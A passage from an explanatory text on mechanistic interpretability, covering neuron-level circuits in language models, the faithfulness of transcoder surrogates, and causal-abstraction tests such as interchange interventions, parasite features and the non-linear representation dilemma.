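Researchers can trace a circuit through neurons without a surrogate, by running the original model unchanged and working out which neurons matter. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, after "The secretaries near the cars", the model should prefer "have" to "has".

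They scored each unit's influence on that preference, kept the highest-scoring units and fixed all the others at their average values. They measured the result as

faithfulness = (circuit − all averaged) ÷ (full model − all averaged)

Each term is the difference between the model's scores for the correct and incorrect verbs. If that difference is 4 in the full model, 0 with every unit set to its average value, and 3.6 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is 0.9.

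Arora and colleagues found that the size of the circuit depended heavily on where in the MLP layer they made the cut. Earlier comparisons had used the layer's output, a vector of 4,096 numbers. Moving the cut back by one matrix multiplication, to the 14,336 neuron activations, made the circuits about 100 times smaller at a similar level of faithfulness. They found a comparable reduction in Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

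Their explanation is that the layer applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which encourages individual neurons to take on distinct roles. Nothing similar encourages the individual numbers in the output to do so. Each neuron adds a whole vector to the output, so preserving one neuron's contribution can require keeping thousands of output numbers.

Changing how they scored influence also helped. They first averaged gradients over ten steps between two inputs, then switched to RelP, which takes a single gradient while holding attention patterns, normalization and part of each neuron's gate fixed. With RelP, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly, and setting those neurons to their average activations removed nearly all of it. SAE features did not give noticeably smaller circuits. The experiment did not include transcoders, and its sentences followed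 four simple templates.

One case study gave results closer to the earlier work with CLTs. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model used 257 neurons with high scores. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 whose descriptions made sense and sorted them into groups like those found with CLTs, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name another state's capital, but changing the group for the general idea of a state did not alter the top answer. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

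Neuron graphs also have lower replacement scores than the best transcoder graphs. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests with 10 to 100 units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than pruned neurons, but TopK transcoders did not. A graph that includes every neuron scores exactly 1 because it has no reconstruction error, but it is far too large to read.

### Claims about late and early layers

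In most of these models, features in late layers are more likely than those in earlier layers to match a neuron. When a feature matches a neuron, researchers can test that neuron in the original model, without the surrogate. If the feature seems to promote an answer, suppressing the neuron should weaken that answer. The neuron may also be active on unrelated texts, so a match does not guarantee that the feature's description is complete.

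The evidence about early layers is thinner, but it does not show that transcoders are wrong there. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may mix more meanings, which would make them less useful as targets for a sparse surrogate. The phrase experiment is consistent with this, because neurons in the first six layers carried the information only in combination. Transcoders may be most useful for reading these layers, even though transcoder features are harder to connect to the model's own units there.

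Neurons in early layers can still belong to a circuit. Arora and colleagues found neurons for subject-verb agreement spread fairly evenly through the model, whereas the circuits based on MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two layers. In the Dallas example, one of the selected neurons was in the first layer, though it responded mainly to Houston.

Depth is also only a rough guide. The comparisons of random starts used layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, about two thirds of the way up, so they do not show whether early features recur less often. In Qwen 3 1.7B, neuron features made up 26 percent of active features in the early half but 14 percent in the late half. A claim about a particular feature at any depth therefore requires comparing that feature with the neurons in its own layer.

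## When a finding about the surrogate holds for the original network

When a transcoder feature matches a neuron, researchers can test that neuron in the original network. Most findings about a surrogate have no such counterpart, and whether they hold for the original network depends on how much the researcher claims. Researchers commonly make five claims, and each needs its own test.

| Claim | Test | What a pass leaves open |
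|---|---|---|
| The hybrid predicts the network's outputs | Compare final outputs on held-out data, with deletion of the segment as a control | The back may barely use the segment |
| The interface carries certain information | Train a simple readout, called a probe, to recover it from the activations | The network may not use that information |
| The surrogate matches the segment's function on the data tested | Give both the same inputs and compare their outputs | They may differ on other inputs |
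| The surrogate matches that function on new data | Repeat the comparison on kinds of input that played no part in the fitting | They may reach the same output by different steps |
| The surrogate takes the same steps | Change an intermediate value in both and compare the effects | A different account may pass the same test |

The table orders the claims from weak to strong, but they don't form a strict chain of implication. For example, an interface can carry information that a poor surrogate fails to use.

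Agreement between the hybrid's outputs and the original network's can be very weak evidence about the interface. Replacing layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B with equations did little damage, but so did deleting the layer. The hybrid's success was therefore almost no evidence about what the layer's output carried.

A probe can also succeed on information that the network does not use. Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and also copies x into a neuron with no outgoing connections. A probe can read x from that neuron perfectly, yet changing the neuron has no effect on the answer. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar construction to show that probes cannot measure what a representation does. Even information that the network does use may come from a different computation, as when the front of a colour classifier supplied usable classes to the back of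 a digit classifier.

### Surrogates on new kinds of input

A surrogate can match a network closely on familiar data and diverge from it elsewhere. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested this with two-layer transformers that predict closing brackets. In a sequence such as "([]){", the next closing bracket has to match the most recent bracket still open. The training set had 200,000 sequences, with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep.

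The second attention layer finds the open bracket by comparing a vector at the current position, the query, with a vector at each earlier position, the key. The researchers simplified this step in three ways:

- They kept only the few directions along which the queries and keys varied most.
- They replaced each query and key with the centre of the nearest cluster.
- They put all the attention on the highest-scoring position.

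With only four directions, the simplified model almost always made the same prediction as the original on sequences whose bracket pattern had appeared in training. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. A researcher relying on the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

The third simplification erred in the opposite direction. It matched the original on unfamiliar patterns, but did slightly better than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where the original was right about 75 percent of the time. A simplified model that matches the original on one kind of new input may therefore not match it on another.

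Friedman and colleagues traced some of the errors to the simplified vectors, which preserved coarse features, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but lost finer distinctions that the original network needed for harder sequences. A direction can account for little of the variance in the training data and still be essential on new data. Fitting the simplification to more varied data might help, but it could still drop features that the network represents weakly.

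The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. The researchers simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the prediction stayed the same, using only characters that the original model predicted correctly. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it did not clearly drop on more deeply nested Java. Simplifying a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the text had the largest effect, reducing agreement on repeated words to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages.

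These are small models, and the experiments simplified only one component at a time. Friedman and colleagues suggest that simplifying a whole circuit might cause larger discrepancies, which would be a concern for hybrids that replace every MLP layer.

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, found a related drop with a surrogate for a whole network. Eshbaugh trained the network to predict California house prices on homes in the middle 80 percent of the income range, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula explained about 65 percent of their variance within that range, but only 29 percent for the lowest-income tenth of homes.

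For the highest-income tenth, the formula matched the network about as well as it did in the middle range, but it predicted actual prices better than the network did. As with the equations for dark matter, a surrogate's accuracy on real data is a poor guide to whether it describes the network.

### Swapping intermediate values

Testing whether a surrogate takes the same steps requires changing something inside both systems. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a more complicated system, and it makes this requirement precise. Let τ translate the network's state into the algorithm's state, and let ω translate a change to the network into a change to the algorithm. For every permitted change i,

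τ(network after i) = algorithm after ω(i)

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change and making it in the algorithm. The algorithm can be a surrogate, with its features as the intermediate values.

Researchers usually make these changes with interchange interventions, which replace an activation with the one the network produces on another input. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network first computes x + y at some location and then adds z:

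1. Run the network on (1, 2, 3), which gives 6.
2. Run it on (4, 5, 6) and record the activation at the chosen location.
3. Run it on (1, 2, 3) again, with the recorded activation in place of its own.

If the location holds x + y, the network should now add 4 + 5 to 3 and return 12.

That result alone would not confirm the hypothesis, because the answer would also be 12 if the location held y + z (1 + 5 + 6) or x + z. Taking the activation from (4, 6, 9) instead distinguishes the three possibilities, since the predicted answer is 13 for x + y, 15 for x + z and 16 for y + z. Researchers therefore test many pairs of inputs and report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

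Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran this experiment in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using a version of GPT-2 small they had trained to add three numbers, x, y and z, each from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each number separately. By layer 11, only the complete sum passed the test. In between, no partial sum was fully accurate at any layer, but x + y did better than the other two, probably because the model processes its input from left to right and can combine x with y before it reaches z.

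The hypothesis that a layer holds the complete sum passed at every layer, including those where the model had apparently not started adding. This hypothesis is easy to confirm because it has hardly any internal structure. Swapping everything the model needs to know about the input also swaps the final answer, whether or not the addition has happened yet.

### Many explanations for one network

Passing every interchange intervention still doesn't make an explanation unique. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to search exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. There is more than one way to build XOR from simpler operations, such as

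(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The researchers first listed every subnetwork that could compute XOR by itself, then every consistent way of reading each subnetwork's neurons as logic gates. They found 85 subnetworks with an average of 536 readings each, or about 45,500 explanations in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for neurons that could hold their intermediate values. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, with a total of 159 ways to map them onto the network. Many of these mappings conflict because they attribute different algorithms to the network or locate the same algorithm in different parts of it.

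As the hidden layers widened from 2 to 5 neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from subnetworks, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Training one network to compute several logic gates reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Spare capacity may therefore be part of why there were so many explanations, since a network that computes more gates has fewer unused neurons that could support an alternative one.

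Some of the subnetworks probably differ only in connections that do very little, so the totals may overstate the practical problem. The networks are also far smaller than a language model. But the last few layers of a larger digit classifier still contained 3,209 valid subnetworks, and Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate. Similarly, two transcoders trained from different random starts can imitate the same layer with largely different features.

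### Mappings that do the work themselves

The ambiguity gets worse when researchers can choose freely how to translate between the network and the algorithm. They need some freedom because a network rarely stores an intermediate value in a few dedicated neurons. A common method, distributed alignment search, trains a rotation of the activations into new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of those coordinates between two inputs, then rotates the result back.

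*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where each value is in the network. Locating the values also requires each of the algorithm's variables to correspond to a separate group of network variables. But this condition rules out little if the mapping can first recombine the activations arbitrarily.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the mapping between network and algorithm is unrestricted, any algorithm for a task fits any network that performs it. The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that different inputs always produce different activations, that every output can be produced by some activation at each layer, and that the network has enough room for the algorithm's variables.

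The proof works because the activations still identify the input. A sufficiently flexible mapping can recover the necessary information about both inputs, compute the algorithm's output after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the rest of the network give that output. The mapping is then computing the algorithm itself, much as a stitching connector can learn a task that neither half of the network has learned.

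This also happened in practice. The researchers used sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and the model has to name the recipient. They hypothesized that the model represents the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear mapping, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 percent even in language models with random, untrained weights.

Flexible mappings can also change a conclusion about where in a network something happens. In a small network that compared two pairs of objects, linear mappings were much less accurate in the third layer than in earlier ones, but nonlinear mappings were nearly perfect in every layer.

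### Limits on the mapping

One possible safeguard is to allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones. In the experiment with names, linear mappings approached perfect accuracy only once the model was fully trained, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's own performance during training, which makes them look more trustworthy. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues could not find a principled argument for the restriction, since a network might store some information nonlinearly. The linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may have learned part of it themselves.

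Another check is to test the mapping on inputs unlike those used to train it. A nonlinear mapping trained on one set of names had low accuracy on another set. The theorem guarantees that a perfect mapping exists, but not that it can be learned from limited data or that the learned version will work on new inputs.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. They separate implementing an algorithm, in a minimal sense, from having that algorithm as a good explanation. One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose a system receives a, b, c and d and has to say whether the two pairs are alike in being equal or unequal. It computes

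p = whether a equals b

r = the final answer, directly from all four inputs

It then outputs r and never uses p. A researcher can nevertheless define

q = whether p equals r

This q is always true when c equals d and false otherwise. In the new coordinates, the system appears to compare each pair separately and then compare p with q, although it computes the answer in one step. To imitate a change to p in the two-step algorithm, the researcher has to replace the function that computes r, because changing p itself would have no effect.

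Under Geiger, Harding and Icard's minimal definition, the system implements the two-step algorithm as long as artificial mappings are permitted. They argue that whether the algorithm also explains the system's success depends on what a researcher wants to predict. If a system really compares the pairs separately, it should be able to apply that comparison to a new kind of object in the same task once it learns to recognise the object. An artificial mapping gives no reason to expect this. They therefore favour mappings that use variables native to the system, but they allow that the right restrictions may differ between systems and tasks.

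### False features found by linear mappings

Allowing only linear mappings does not completely solve the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that a linear mapping can join two unrelated directions in a network, one that distinguishes the inputs and another that changes the output. They call the result a parasite feature.

In their main example, the false hypothesis is that a subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. Suppose one activation, g, is −1 for "man" and +1 for "woman", and has no effect on the verb. Another, n, controls the verb, which is plural when n is above zero. In both sentences the subject is singular and n is −1. Now define a new coordinate:

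v = n − g

The mapping translates back using n = v + g. For the sentence about a man, v is −1 − (−1) = 0. If the researcher keeps v at 0 but swaps in g = +1 from the sentence about a woman, the mapping gives n = 0 + 1 = 1, and the verb becomes plural. Gender now seems to control the verb, although the unaltered network uses a singular verb in both sentences.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature in Pythia 1B with a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They also prove that linear mappings of this kind exist whenever one direction separates the inputs clearly enough and another steers the output. Under stricter conditions, a rotation is enough.

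A second case is more worrying because the hypothesis is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds 27 and 64, it might represent the carried 1 as a separate value. If so, swapping in the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a value, but the slightly more flexible mapping found one that passed most of the tests at its best layer.

The model apparently did not rely on the two dimensions that the mapping had found. Removing them lowered accuracy on addition only from 99.1 to 98.8 percent, while removing random pairs left it at 99.1 percent on average. This is strong evidence but not proof, because other parts of the model may have compensated for the removal. The direction that distinguished carrying from not carrying was also at right angles to the one that changed the answer, which supports the same conclusion. For real subject-verb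 agreement, the two corresponding directions could be aligned.

Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues had earlier raised a version of this problem. They described "interpretability illusions", in which an intervention combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a normally dormant direction that affects it. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet this definition, and that the illusions found in practice came from how the researchers had trained and evaluated their method. The exchange suggests that geometry alone shouldn't decide whether an explanation is an illusion. Removing the supposed feature and testing it on new inputs provide separate evidence.

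### What faithfulness is for

Researchers disagree about why a surrogate's faithfulness matters. Some object to an unfaithful surrogate only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. By that standard, the lookup table that replaced the XOR network is a bad surrogate because it fails on some inputs outside its training set. These researchers would accept the table if it were right for every possible input.

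Others think a surrogate can behave identically to the network and still misrepresent how it computes its outputs, just as two programs can multiply correctly by different methods. In their view, testing on new inputs can refute a claim about the network's steps but cannot establish it. Sutter, Yao and colleagues take a similar position, and add that responding correctly to interventions is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

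Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic alternative, which is to accept any explanation good enough for predicting or controlling the network. Several incompatible explanations could then be acceptable at once. They compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If a researcher wants to know what the network actually does, one explanation among thousands is not enough.

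The disagreement narrows once "prediction" covers more than the outputs of an unchanged network. Geiger, Harding and Icard point out that researchers also want to predict what a system will do after further training, and on tasks that nobody has fully specified. For example, two networks could give identical answers to multiplication problems, one by repeated addition and the other from a memorised table. If further training damaged their ability to add, the first would get worse at multiplication, but the second might not.

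Knowing the steps therefore helps predict how a network will behave after it is edited or retrained. If the network will stay fixed, the steps are one source of evidence about its outputs, but testing it directly on varied new inputs may be more useful.

### Partial explanations

An incomplete account can still explain part of what a network does. Geiger, Harding and Icard draw on a view from the philosophy of science in which an explanation identifies what makes a difference to an outcome, shows what would happen if things were different, and gives some control. An account can do all this for some inputs and changes but not all.

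A simple account with a known exception can be more useful than an exact one. Suppose a network correctly judges whether two objects are equal, except for one unequal pair that it treats as equal. An exact algorithm would include that exception as a rule. With a simpler algorithm that leaves it out, we would say the network compares objects and gets one pair wrong, which may be a better guide to its behaviour on other pairs. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that calling something an error depends on preferring the simpler algorithm.

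No single partial sum described GPT-2's middle layers accurately, so Pîslar and colleagues combined several simple algorithms and let the input determine which one applies. For inputs that none of the algorithms describes well, they use an account with no intermediate steps. A researcher can choose a level of accuracy and see how many inputs the algorithms explain at that level. Explaining more inputs generally lowers the accuracy, but at every level the combination explained more inputs than the single algorithms did.

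This flexibility can be abused, because a researcher who drops every input on which an account fails will always get a perfect score. The researcher therefore has to choose the rule for which inputs the account covers using one set of data and test it on another. Otherwise, the rule only describes the inputs on which the account happened to work.

The graph for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku supports only a limited explanation. It correctly predicted the effect of reversing one group of last-digit features, but not of reversing another. This is evidence that separate features influence the last digit of this sum, but it doesn't show that the graph contains the model's whole procedure for addition.
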